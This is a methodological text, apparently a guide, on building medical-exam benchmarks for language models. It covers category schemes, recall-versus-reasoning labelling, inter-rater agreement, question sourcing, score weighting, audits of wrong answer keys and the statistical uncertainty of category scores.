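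China has a separate licensing exam for practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. *TCMD* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the exam's official weights: 50% for clinical practice of traditional medicine, 23.33% for its foundations (including herbal medicine and how prescriptions are composed), 3.33% for classical texts such as the *Treatise on Febrile Diseases*, 20% for Western medicine, and 3.33% for ethics and health law (20 of 600 questions). These weights apply to subjects, and there is no separate set for tasks.

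Yu and colleagues built a 600-question benchmark to the same proportions. GPT-4, now long out of date, answered 67% of the Western medicine questions correctly but only 35% of those on the classical texts. The 35% is imprecise because it represents 7 of 20 questions, but one would expect a lower score there from a model trained mostly on other material. A single score for "Chinese medical licensing questions" would hide this gap. A designer who combines exams from several countries should label the questions specific to one country and report their results separately.

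### A sampling plan for one exam

Exam bodies don't treat the categories as a strict map of the abilities that make up a good doctor; they adapt them to each exam's purpose. NBME's *Family Medicine Modular* puts foundational science inside diagnosis, gives the two together 40–50%, and gives prevention 20–25%, compared with 5–10% in Step 2 CK. All the patients are outpatients. The two exams come from the same organization and share many topics. They differ because the developers wanted a different sample for a different purpose, not because the structure of medical ability changed.

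The Medical Council of Canada gives candidates a separate result for each domain as feedback, but uses a single total score to decide who passes. The Council's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2024* includes results for 4,166 candidates from April 2018, whose diagnosis and management scores correlated at 0.74. The Council treats this and similar correlations as preliminary support for its scoring model's assumption that the whole exam measures one ability.

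Benchmark designers often want fewer categories than an exam has, and a popular set is "knowledge, reasoning and clinical decision", which is usually the designer's own summary of the blueprint. These categories do not match the official definitions of foundational science, diagnosis and management. Most Step 1 questions require the candidate to interpret a graph or table, identify a specimen or solve a problem, and only some test recall alone. The diagnosis group includes knowing the signs and symptoms of a disorder, and the management group includes knowing the side effects of drugs. A model with an excellent memory and little ability to reason could therefore earn marks in all three groups.

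In Canada, "clinical decision" used to be a separate part of the exam. Until recently, candidates answered 210 multiple-choice questions and then worked through 38 decision-making cases with written or menu answers, the format that predicted complaints better in the study by Tamblyn and colleagues. According to the Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE*, the exam now consists of 230 multiple-choice questions that test both medical knowledge and clinical decision-making. The eight domains have not changed, so a reader can't tell from a category's name how candidates had to show the ability.

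A designer can still use three broad labels if they suit the claim and the benchmark's documentation lists the official tasks included in each. Labelling individual questions is harder. Canadian question writers choose a dimension of care and a physician activity, then write a question to fit, often to fill a gap in the bank. A benchmark designer usually starts with finished questions and has to decide what each one tests.

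## Choosing categories and labelling questions

The categories in medical benchmarks have come from official lists, instructions written for a language model, a panel of doctors, and the stages of the exam itself. The choice of categories affects the results, because a question that counts as diagnosis in one benchmark can count as decision-making in another.

### Four sources of categories

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) presents 68,119 questions from past Chinese licensing exams, with detailed labels for the 6,811 in the test set. Some of the labels come from the World Health Organization's disease groups, a Chinese government directory of clinical departments, and an education ministry list of medical disciplines. About a third of the test questions fit no disease group, and more than a quarter fit no department.

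The official lists also don't cover what the candidate has to do, so two medical professionals on the team devised four competencies. These differ from the clinical medicine exam's own parts, which *Guiding Clinical Reasoning with Large Language Models via Knowledge Seeds* (Wu, Wu and Yang, 2024) lists as preventive medicine, preclinical medicine, clinical medicine and medical humanities. The table shows CMExam's competencies and the accuracy of two models, both long superseded.

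| Competency | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, including telling similar diseases apart | 70.1% | 50.9% |
| Public health law and ethics | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| Medical fundamentals | 58.3% | 44.6% |
| Treatment | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Questions that fit none of the four | 54.8% | 30.4% |

GPT-4 did 12 points better on diagnosis than on fundamentals, which is odd because diagnosis relies on them. The paper attributes this to the models having seen too little medical text in training. But CMExam also includes pharmacy exams, and GPT-4 answered only 45% of the traditional Chinese pharmacy questions correctly, compared with 68% in clinical medicine. If more of the fundamentals questions come from pharmacy, which seems likely, the difference between subjects explains part of the gap between competencies. Scores for each combination of competency and discipline would settle this.

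*MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu et al., 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 4,460 difficult questions, mostly from American licensing and specialty exams, into diagnosis, treatment and basic medicine. The published instructions to the model show where borderline tasks belong. Predicting the course of a disease and choosing further examinations count as diagnosis, while prevention and lifestyle advice count as treatment. Basic medicine covers anatomy and general science, but also "understanding" diseases and procedures, which is hard to separate from the other two categories.

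*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its categories on the work of general practitioners rather than on an exam. A panel of ten medical experts and two medical informatics specialists used the Delphi method, in which experts give their views over several rounds until they reach a consensus. After three rounds, the panel had six weighted primary indicators: diagnosis (40%), decision-making (30%), basic medical knowledge (10%), health management (10%), health economics (5%), and medical ethics and humanities (5%). These are divided into fourteen secondary indicators. Diagnosis, for example, includes taking a history, recognizing emergencies and deciding when to refer a patient.

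GPBench, the benchmark built on this model, includes 3,661 multiple-choice questions. Existing Chinese question sets had few questions for some indicators, so doctors had to add more from other sources. Even so, one language model's health economics score was 81.8%, with an uncertainty of 8.2 points, which matches 18 correct answers out of 22. A panel can easily define a category that exam questions barely cover or cannot properly test. For example, a multiple-choice question labelled "history taking" shows at best that the model knows what to ask.

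Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, needed separate tests of knowledge and reasoning to study how training on textbook material and training on patient cases affect a model. The American questions in MedQA are already marked as either Step 1 or Steps 2 and 3, so the team counted the Step 1 questions as knowledge and the rest as reasoning. This method requires no new labelling, and anyone can reproduce it exactly.

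### One patient under four schemes

The thyroid patient from the first section shows how much the schemes differ. Each question in the table uses the same vignette with a different last line. Some of the CMExam labels are a matter of judgement, because the scheme names its competencies but doesn't define them in detail.

| Last line of the question | CMExam | MedXpertQA | GPBench | Fan and colleagues |
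|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which receptor do the patient's antibodies activate? | Fundamentals | Basic medicine | Basic medical knowledge | Knowledge, if from Step 1 |
| What is the most likely diagnosis? | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Knowledge if from Step 1, reasoning if from Step 2 or 3 |
| Which test should the doctor order next? | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Decision-making | Reasoning, if from Step 2 or 3 |
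| Which drug should the doctor prescribe? | Treatment | Treatment | Decision-making | Reasoning, if from Step 2 or 3 |
| Which change of habit would best protect her eyes? | Treatment | Treatment | Health management | Reasoning, if from Step 2 or 3 |

The question about which test to order next changes category the most. Li and colleagues group the choice of tests with the treatment plan, and the interpretation of test results with diagnosis. A model that orders the wrong tests would therefore lose marks for diagnosis on MedXpertQA but for decision-making on GPBench, so comparing its diagnosis scores on the two benchmarks would be misleading. Under the shortcut, the same plain diagnostic question gets different labels depending on which exam paper it came from.

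GPBench also allows several labels for one question. In one example from Li and colleagues, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis has taken anti-inflammatory drugs for years and is now anaemic, and the candidate must find the false statement about her anaemia. The question counts towards diagnosis, identifying complications and managing drug side effects. These labels are fair, but one wrong answer lowers three scores, and a reader may mistake that for a broad weakness.

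### Whether a question tests recall or reasoning

The distinction between recall and reasoning is the one designers most want to report and the hardest to label. The blueprint gives little support for labelling Step 1 questions as recall and later ones as reasoning, because Step 1 is far from a test of pure recall. Models' scores do not show a clear divide either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Roy, Khatua and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 chose the wrong option in 16.7% of 2,771 Step 1 questions and 19.9% of 2,301 questions from Steps 2 and 3. However, similar error rates are weak evidence on their own, because an obscure fact can be as difficult as a complicated case.

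The experiment by Fan and colleagues is a better test of the shortcut, because it changes what the models have learned. They trained one copy of each small model on textbook material and another on an equal amount of patient cases. If the Steps measured different abilities, the textbook copy should do better on Step 1 and the case copy on the later Steps. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the textbook copy was ahead by 0.3 points on Step 1, and the case copy was ahead by 0.5 points on Steps 2 and 3. Each gap is two or three questions. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gaps were 0.5 and 3 points. All four differences are in the expected direction, but only the last is more than a few questions.

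The training made a large difference, though splitting MedQA by Step barely revealed it. When predicting from hospital records where a patient would go after discharge, the Qwen copy trained on cases was right 52% of the time and the copy trained on textbooks 26%.

A more basic difficulty is that the need for reasoning may depend on the test-taker rather than the question. Zuo and colleagues class as reasoning a MedQA question in which a three-year-old boy has a barking cough and noisy breathing, and the candidate must choose what a chest X-ray will probably show. A student might work from the cough to croup, then to a swollen windpipe, and then to the narrowed airway on the film, known as the steeple sign. A paediatrician has seen enough such children to know the answer at once. A language model trained on many passages that contain both "barking cough" and "steeple sign" may not need the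 intermediate steps either, and a test-taker who has memorized this exact case needs no reasoning.

Adding a complication to a question can prevent a candidate from answering by simple association, but only if the candidate has not memorized the exception. If the thyroid patient were also ten weeks pregnant, methimazole, the usual drug, would no longer be the best choice, and a candidate who had only learned to connect Graves disease with methimazole would get the question wrong. But exam guides teach this exception too, so a well-prepared candidate may know it by heart. The number of steps a question requires therefore depends on which facts the test-taker has already stored together. A designer can still define a reasoning question as one that a newly qualified doctor, seeing the case for the first time, would have to work out. That definition describes how such a doctor would reach the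 answer, so a correct answer from a model does not prove that the model reasoned.

### How researchers have separated the two

Early benchmarks used long lists of question types. For *MedMCQA* (2022), a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, researchers sorted a random quarter of the questions by hand into nine types. These include factual questions, comparisons of several options, and "multi-hop" questions, which require information from more than one passage. They also include "fill in the blanks", which describes a question's wording rather than how people answer it. *Med-HALT* (2023) has six types and separates diagnosis from fact-based reasoning, even though doctors need fact-based reasoning to make a diagnosis.

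Zuo and colleagues used only two labels, reasoning and understanding, which were separate from the three task labels. GPT-4o assigned them after receiving each question with its answer and an expert's explanation. It had to consider how much information the question contained, and the number and complexity of the steps in the solution. The published averages suggest that about three quarters of the text-only questions were labelled as reasoning. Experts then reviewed 890 of the labels and rejected 39, or 4.4%. This is encouraging, but reviewers tend to be more likely to accept an existing label than to choose the same one themselves.

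*Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) later used these labels to train a classifier based on PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text. The paper describes the labels as expert annotations, although GPT-4o made them. When applied to other medical benchmarks, the classifier labelled only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy. Reasoning questions tend to be much longer than knowledge questions, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize length. To check it, a medical expert labelled 100 questions without seeing the classifier's labels, a stricter test than reviewing existing labels.

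*MediQAl* (2025) applies nearly the same instructions to French exam questions but leaves out the answer and explanation, so the labelling model must judge how complicated a solution is without seeing one. If these benchmarks all show that models do worse on reasoning questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because their labels come from nearly the same instructions.

Scores can also help check the labels. Some models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which should help more with reasoning questions than with understanding questions. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, one such model tested by Zuo and colleagues, fit this pattern. It scored 4.7 points higher than the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning questions and 2.6 points lower on understanding questions. However, DeepSeek-R1, which also writes out its working, beat DeepSeek-V3 by similar margins on both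 types, 14.0 points on reasoning questions and 12.4 on understanding questions. Either the working also helps models retrieve facts, or many questions labelled "understanding" also require reasoning.

Many questions require both knowledge and reasoning, but an either-or label doesn't show this. In a separate analysis, Fan and colleagues rated questions independently on knowledge and reasoning, which produced four groups. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B before any extra training.

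| | Low reasoning demand | High reasoning demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge demand | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| High knowledge demand | 58.1% | 44.0% |

High reasoning demand made no difference to the model's score on questions that needed little knowledge, but lowered it by 14 points on questions that needed a lot. A designer using a single label would probably have reported that the model was bad at reasoning. The 73.0% for questions that need much reasoning but little medical knowledge is imprecise, since the published percentages fit a total of only 63 questions. Medical exams seem to contain few questions of this kind. Rating the two demands separately takes a little more work than choosing between two labels, but it is the best method tried so far.

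### A labelling procedure

Labelling starts with a codebook, a document that defines every category and lists what it includes and excludes. The definitions should settle where to put questions that existing schemes classify differently, such as those about choosing a test, screening healthy people, predicting the course of a disease and recognizing a drug's side effects. Each category also needs a few example questions, including one that looks as if it belongs there but does not. The codebook should include a label for questions that fit no other category, because raters without one will put such questions in the vaguest category.

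The codebook also needs a rule for questions that fit two categories. CMExam's guidelines and the MedXpertQA instructions both require the most relevant category, which leaves the decision to the rater's judgment. A firmer rule is to label each question by its last line and its options. If all the options are drugs, the question counts as treatment, even if it also requires a diagnosis. The alternative is to allow several labels per question, as in GPBench, and report how many questions each pair of categories shares.

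Roy and colleagues show how to test a codebook before relying on it. They classified mistakes in GPT-4's explanations rather than exam questions, but the work is similar. Two recent medical graduates helped write the guidelines and revise the categories over several rounds. A pilot group with medical training then applied them and reported what was unclear, and the two graduates helped correct the problems before the main study.

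In the main round, at least two medically trained raters label every question independently. They should not see each other's labels, a model's suggestions or any model's test results. A rater who knows that a model failed a question may be tempted to label it a reasoning question. The designer calculates agreement before the raters discuss their labels, because the discussion is meant to resolve every disagreement.

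Somebody then has to settle the remaining disagreements. For CMExam, a doctor and a senior doctoral student discussed each one until they agreed, but the paper does not report how often they had disagreed. Discussion can favour the more senior or more stubborn person. When Li and colleagues marked models' answers to patient cases, two experienced general practitioners scored each answer. If their scores differed by more than 10 points on any item, a more senior colleague decided or all three conferred. The same arrangement works for category labels. The designer should publish both original labels and the final one, so that others can recalculate the scores without the disputed questions.

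### Cohen's kappa on a small example

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of questions to which both raters gave the same label. It overstates agreement, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the invented example below, two raters labelled the same 100 questions.

| | Rater B: diagnosis | Rater B: treatment | Rater B: basic science | Total |
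|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: diagnosis | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Rater A: treatment | 8 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| Rater A: basic science | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on the questions along the diagonal, 40 + 20 + 14 = 74, so the observed agreement is 0.74. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two raters' shares for each category and add the results. Both used "diagnosis" for half the questions, "treatment" for 30% and "basic science" for 20%, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

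κ = (0.74 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common but arbitrary convention calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. For a benchmark, the effect of disagreement on scores matters more. Here, rater B puts 10 of rater A's 50 diagnosis questions in other categories. A difference of two or three points between two models' diagnosis scores could come entirely from those 10 questions.

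The designer can also use the table to correct the codebook. Of the 26 disagreements, 14 are between diagnosis and treatment. The designer should read those 14 questions first, and may well find that most are about choosing a medical test. After the designer corrects the codebook, the raters should label a new sample of questions, because they will remember the ones they argued about.

Kappa falls when one category dominates, which is likely with a set such as MedQA that leans towards diagnosis. If both raters label 90% of the questions diagnosis and the other 10% treatment, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is only 0.22. These raters hardly agree on which questions are about treatment, even though their raw agreement is higher than the 74% in the first example. A designer should therefore publish the whole table as well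 as kappa.

### Labels from models and labels from experts

Expert labelling is expensive. Roy and colleagues paid £1,467 to have 300 of GPT-4's answers examined, each by three people with medical or biomedical degrees, which is just under £5 per answer. At that rate, labelling the 376 official USMLE sample questions would cost about £1,800, and labelling CMExam's test set about £33,000. Choosing a category for a question is quicker than finding the mistakes in a long explanation, so labelling would probably cost less than this. The same team paid £112 to generate more than 5,000 explained answers with GPT-4, or about 2 pence each. Having experts label every question is affordable for a small benchmark, but a very large one will almost certainly need a model to draft the labels first.

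Models also label more consistently than people, who get tired and let their standards change. Roy and colleagues' annotators could choose several of nine labels for each answer, and on average two annotators shared 66% of the labels that either had chosen. But a model's consistency depends on the instructions. During the work on CMExam, GPT-4 returned many disease groups that were not in the official classification when the instructions did not list the groups, and it was less accurate when it labelled several questions at once. Models also change. When Roy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 919 questions it had got wrong five months earlier, it answered 23% of them correctly. A designer should record the model's exact version and keep its labels, because a later run may produce different ones. A model that misapplies a category will also repeat the mistake on thousands of questions, whereas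 two experts would at least have disagreed.

The most serious objection is that the labelling model may share its mistakes with the models under test. GPT-4 drafted the CMExam labels and then achieved the best score on the benchmark, and GPT-4o labelled questions for MedXpertQA and was also tested on it. A model that misreads a treatment question as a diagnosis question may both mislabel it and answer it wrongly, which lowers its diagnosis score and makes its treatment score look better than it should. A model may also tend to label questions "reasoning" when they are hard for it, and a low reasoning score would then result from the labelling. Zuo and colleagues reduced this danger by giving the labelling model the answer and explanation and by distinguishing complexity from difficulty in the instructions, but nobody has measured how much of the danger remains.

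A low overall error rate can still leave a small category with many mislabelled questions. Suppose a benchmark has 950 clinical questions and 50 on ethics, and a model labels all 50 ethics questions correctly but also puts 4% of the clinical questions under ethics. The ethics category then has 88 questions, of which 38 (43%) are clinical. Checking a random sample of the whole benchmark would hardly reveal this, since most of the sample would be correctly labelled clinical questions.

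For a benchmark of a few hundred questions, it is best to have two experts label every question. For a larger one, a model that is not being tested can draft the labels. Two experts should then label a random sample and every question in the small categories, without seeing the draft. The designer can report kappa between the two experts and between the model and the experts' final labels. CMExam's reviewers worked from GPT-4's draft, which is faster, but any agreement between them would have partly reflected GPT-4's labels.

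## Assembling the question set and checking its answers

A designer can take questions from past exam papers that an exam body has published, from exam-prep websites and question banks, or from doctors who write new ones. The choice largely determines how reliable the answer key is and whether the designer may publish the questions.

### Official papers, preparation sites and new questions

Official exam papers are the safest source, because anyone can compare the benchmark with the original. *KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,588 questions from Japan's national licensing exams, taken from PDF files that the health ministry issued between 2020 and 2024. The exams cover ten professions: medicine, dentistry, pharmacy, nursing, public health nursing, midwifery, physical therapy, occupational therapy, radiologic technology and optometry.

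Copying questions from official papers can introduce mistakes. The team saved each question as an image, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet converted the image into a record with separate fields for the question, options and answer. The answers came from tables in the official files. Scripts then searched for missing or repeated questions, and human reviewers read selected samples. The team also had to preserve details such as ion charges, isotope numbers and underlining, since a question about an underlined phrase can't be answered without the underlining. Checking samples finds frequent mistakes but will probably miss an isolated one, such as a misread decimal point in a drug dose.

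The origin of MedQA, the most widely used set, is less clear. Its English part has 12,723 questions, of which 10,178 are for training models, 1,272 for adjusting them and 1,273 for the final test. Vals AI, a company that ranks models, describes the questions as collected from the US licensing exam (USMLE). *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) calls them "USMLE-style" and refers to their source as a question bank. The second description is safer to rely on, and it means the USMLE's committees may never have reviewed the answer key.

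*Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* uses past Chinese licensing questions collected from the internet. The exam does not come with explanations, so the paper takes them from commercial preparation sites, which had one for 85% of the questions. Such explanations help a reviewer understand an answer in the key, but they are weak evidence that the answer is right, because a site that has the wrong answer will usually explain it as if it were correct.

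New questions avoid these problems and can fill gaps in the blueprint, but they cost the most. Rewriting existing questions is cheaper but can introduce errors, so rewritten questions need the same review as new ones. When Zuo and colleagues altered questions and added answer options for MedXpertQA, expert reviewers found 399 text-only questions with options that did not fit. They also found inconsistent information in 73 text-only questions and 217 questions with images.

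Finding a question online does not give a designer permission to republish it. The wording normally belongs to the exam body or company that produced it, and question banks often forbid copying in their terms of use. It is best for the designer to ask permission before anyone spends money on labelling. If the owner permits research but not publication, the designer can still release the scores, category labels and question numbers so that others with access can rebuild the set.

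### Duplicates, images and translation

The CMExam team started with 96,161 questions and kept 68,119 after removing duplicates, questions that depended on images or tables, and any question containing the word "graph" or "table". The keyword filter is easy to reproduce but crude. An English version would delete a question about a patient on an operating table and keep one that refers to "the X-ray shown here". A designer should read samples of both the deleted and the remaining questions.

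Duplicates are common across benchmarks too. *MExAS* (2026), a test of how thoroughly AI systems search through documents, uses clinical notes made from exam questions. Of 4,600 notes based on three exam benchmarks other than MedQA, 383 (8%) repeated a case from a set based on MedQA. Merging these benchmarks without checking would count the same cases twice. If one copy were in the training part and the other in the test part, the model would also have seen the answer. Searching for identical text isn't enough, because a preparation site may change a patient's age or the order of the options. Two questions with the same vignette and different last lines can both stay, but the designer should treat them as related when calculating uncertainty.

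In the same work, 48 of 531 notes (9%) from the text-only, MedQA-based set mentioned a missing figure. Describing the figure in words can make the question answerable, but it changes what the question tests. A candidate who reads "ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF" has to remember that this pattern suggests a heart attack affecting the lower wall of the heart, but no longer has to interpret the electrocardiogram.

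Leaving out every image question also distorts the exam's blueprint. In KokushiMD-10, which keeps them, 19.7% of questions have images, and the share is highest in dentistry. A text-only version would lose a larger share of the dentistry exam than of the nursing exam, which is mostly text.

Even if a benchmark keeps the exam's images, its questions may not test whether a model can read them. Liu and colleagues ran some models with and without the images. On the medicine exam, GPT-4o, since superseded, averaged 437 points with them and 433 without, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 390 with them and 414 without. Either these models could make little use of the images or the text was enough to answer most of the questions. A designer can find out which by having doctors answer the image questions without seeing the images.

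Translation introduces other faults. Drug names differ between countries (adrenaline is epinephrine in the United States), and so do units. The fasting blood glucose threshold for diabetes is 126 in milligrams per decilitre but 7.0 in millimoles per litre. A translator may also choose a word that makes a distractor correct. KokushiMD-10 comes with an English version, but the Japanese text should remain the reference for scores. Before publishing results on a translation, a designer should have a bilingual doctor answer the translated questions without seeing the key.

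### How the weights change the total

After filtering, the remaining pool rarely has the same proportion of questions in each category as the exam. The CMExam team divided its questions at random into training, development and test sets, so the test set reflects the mix of questions that were available online and passed the filters. Its most common disease group is the disease patterns of traditional medicine. A designer who wants a total score that represents a particular exam has to sample separately within each category, or calculate a score for each category and then weight the scores.

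A hypothetical model illustrates the effect. It scores 98% on knowledge, 92% on diagnosis, 85% on management, and 80% on communication and practice, which includes professionalism, patient safety and practice-based learning. The table uses the midpoints of the USMLE's published ranges, scaled so each column adds up to 100% apart from rounding.

| Category | Model's score | Weight in Step 1 | Weight in Step 2 CK | Weight in Step 3 |
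|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (foundational science) | 98% | 65.0% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Diagnosis | 92% | 22.5% | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| Management | 85% | 0% | 41.4% | 33.7% |
| Communication and practice | 80% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| **Total score** | | **94.4%** | **87.1%** | **87.9%** |

The scaling is necessary because the midpoints don't always add up to 100. In Step 2 CK, they come to 40 for diagnosis, 39.5 for management and 16 for the rest, a total of 95.5. The total score is therefore:

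(40 × 92 + 39.5 × 85 + 16 × 80) / 95.5 = 87.1

The model's abilities are the same in all three columns, but it scores 7 points higher on Step 1 than on Step 2 CK. This is because Step 1 has no management category, and almost two thirds of its questions are in the model's best subject. A company that reported only the Step 1 total would be reporting an accurate score, but one that makes the model look better. Two models' totals are comparable only if they come from the same mix of questions. A reader who has the category scores can calculate the total for any other mix.

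Using the midpoints of the Step 2 CK ranges affects the score far less than the choice of exam does. Any combination of weights that the ranges allow would give this model a score between 86.4% and 87.6%.

Weighting cannot make up for a category with too few questions. Suppose the Step 2 CK benchmark has 200 diagnosis questions but only 20 on communication and practice. After weighting, each of the 20 moves the total by 0.84 points, four times as much as a diagnosis question. If the answer key is wrong for one of them, the total may be wrong by nearly a point. It is better to find or write more questions for the small category.

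### Why answer keys are wrong

Some answer keys were wrong from the start, because the question's author made a mistake or somebody copied the wrong letter, and others became wrong later. For example, in 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which people at average risk should start screening for colorectal cancer from 50 to 45. An older question about a healthy 46-year-old may have "no screening yet" as its key, and a model that follows the current guideline would be marked wrong.

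The old American answer key is still correct in England, where routine bowel cancer screening starts at 50. A designer should therefore store the exam year and country with every question, and include both in the instructions to the model if the answer depends on them.

A question can also be faulty even if its answer key has no error. If the vignette refers to a missing photograph of a rash, the keyed diagnosis may be right, but a test-taker can only guess at it. Other questions have two equally defensible options, often because they ask for the "best next step" when good doctors would choose either.

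### How often doctors reject the key

Saab and colleagues, who were developing Google's Med-Gemini models, recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States to check the whole MedQA test set, with at least three examining each question. The physicians first answered without seeing the key, choosing more than one option if they wished, and noted any missing information. They then saw the key and could change their answer. If a physician's final answer left out the keyed option, the team counted it as a vote that the key was wrong.

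To avoid depending on one group of physicians, the researchers repeatedly drew random committees of three from those who had rated each question. On average, the committees agreed unanimously that 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% had a wrong answer key and 0.7% had several correct answers. Together, these made 7.4% of the test set unfit, or about 94 of 1,273 questions. When a majority vote was enough to reject a question, the researchers discarded up to 20.9%.

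The true share of wrong keys could be higher or lower than 2.9%. The physicians' answers overlapped by only about 50% before they saw the key and by about 75% afterwards. Some physicians presumably noticed their own mistakes, but others may have deferred to the key because it looked authoritative, which would hide errors. On the other hand, they spent about four minutes on each question, were not told to look anything up, and answered many questions from specialties outside primary care, so three generalists could have agreed on the same wrong answer.

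Doctors had more time in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). Two practising clinicians worked through 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the key. They could consult online sources and reported a median of 29 minutes per question. Neither clinician gave the keyed answer on 97 of the questions (30%). The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so this rate can't be applied to MedQA as a whole, and the researchers note that the clinicians' British training may explain some of the disagreements. The clinicians also saw GPT-4's long answer to each question, but not the key. GPT-4's answer usually conflicted with the key, so seeing it may have led them away from the keyed answer.

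In November 2026, *From Small to Large* described a much cheaper audit of multiple-choice medical questions, with a model as the reviewer. The audit covered 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve had answered correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question, then judged the answer key without knowing which group the question came from. A second reviewer was told to defend the key, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

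Of the 612 keys, 125 failed both reviews, in some cases because the key was outdated or a second answer was defensible. Removing these questions raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking. Among the questions that no model got right, there were 94 in which at least eight models chose the same unkeyed option, and reviewers upheld the objection to the key in 59 of those questions. A doctor should therefore first check questions where most models choose the same unkeyed option.

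The reviewer could share the tested models' mistakes, and the researchers have released the rejected questions with the reasons for rejection so that clinicians can check them. The selection of questions is another limitation. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, also began their audit of MedQA with the questions that models had answered incorrectly. This saves work, but it misses wrong keys that models happen to match, and removing only questions that models fail will almost certainly raise their scores. The 60 questions that every model had answered correctly were a sensible safeguard, and the published counts imply that at most 6 of them had a rejected key.

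Ideally, two doctors licensed in the exam's country answer every question before they see the key. If the benchmark is too large for that, they can check a random sample, plus the questions where models agree on an answer that differs from the key. In both cases, the designer should decide which questions to exclude before calculating any model's score, and report the results with and without them.

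### The perfect score on MedQA

In September 2026 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, announced that its new model Darwin had scored 100%. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, described this as the first perfect result on MedQA. The company had already announced a score of 100% on the USMLE itself in August 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*, but that score was for a different set of questions.

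Darwin answered 660 of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. On the same 660, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two mistakes), Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% (five) and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (six). The meaning of Darwin's score depends on how OpenEvidence chose the questions, which TechTarget does not explain.

If 2.9% of the keys in the full test set are wrong, that is about 37 keys. A random selection of 660 questions would include about 19 of them, and would almost certainly include at least one. To score 100% on such a selection, Darwin must have given about 19 answers that a panel of American doctors had unanimously rejected.

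Med-Gemini often gave the keyed answer even when a MedQA question was faulty. Its accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8% when Saab and colleagues removed the faulty questions, and the percentages imply that it had matched the key on roughly four out of five of them. Most of the removed questions lacked information or had more than one good answer, so matching the key was not always a medical mistake. But Google had also trained the model on MedQA's training questions, and a model can learn from such material which answer a question's author probably wanted.

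*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) warns that developers increasingly use benchmark labels to train models as well as to measure them. If a label is wrong, training rewards the model for giving the wrong answer.

There are two more innocent explanations. Somebody may have removed the faulty questions beforehand, which would also explain why three competing models scored above 99%. In that case 100% is a real achievement on a cleaner test, but it isn't comparable with scores on all 1,273 questions. Or the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the keys. OpenEvidence could settle the matter by publishing the list of 660 questions and Darwin's answers to those with disputed keys.

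Even if every answer key is right, the result does not establish that Darwin is better than its closest competitor. Claude Fable 5 missed only two of the 660 questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 99.6% would get them all right about 7% of the time. When scores are this high, a couple of doubtful answer keys can decide the ranking.

### What medical benchmarks most often lack

A usable benchmark needs more than a correct answer key. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for assessing medical benchmarks across five stages, from design to governance. They applied it to 56 existing benchmarks and found that these often had a weak connection to clinical practice, lacked protection against contamination, and neglected two aspects of safety: whether a model's performance holds up when test conditions change, and whether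 the model recognizes its own uncertainty.

Taking questions from a licensing exam does not by itself fix any of these problems. Published exam papers are among the easiest texts for a developer to include in training data, deliberately or not, and a format that requires one of five letters leaves the model no way to express doubt. A designer can keep some newly written questions private, and can add an "I don't know" option or ask for a probability with each answer.

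Governance, the last stage on the checklist, matters more for medical questions than for most others because the correct answers change. Someone has to receive complaints about the answer key, have doctors rule on them, and issue numbered versions of the question set. Anyone publishing a score should report the version used, since models tested before and after a correction have taken slightly different exams.

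## Testing whether the categories measure separate abilities

Only the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models can show whether 31 "communication" questions all measure one ability, and whether that ability differs from the one the diagnosis questions measure. Even if two experts agree on the category, their agreement does not show either. Before looking for a pattern, a designer should know how strong a pattern chance alone could produce.

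### How far chance can move a category score

If a model answers 26 of 31 questions correctly, its score is 84%. The usual rough margin of error at the 95% level, where p is the share correct and n the number of questions, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for this model is 13 points. A score of 84% on 100 questions has a margin of 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

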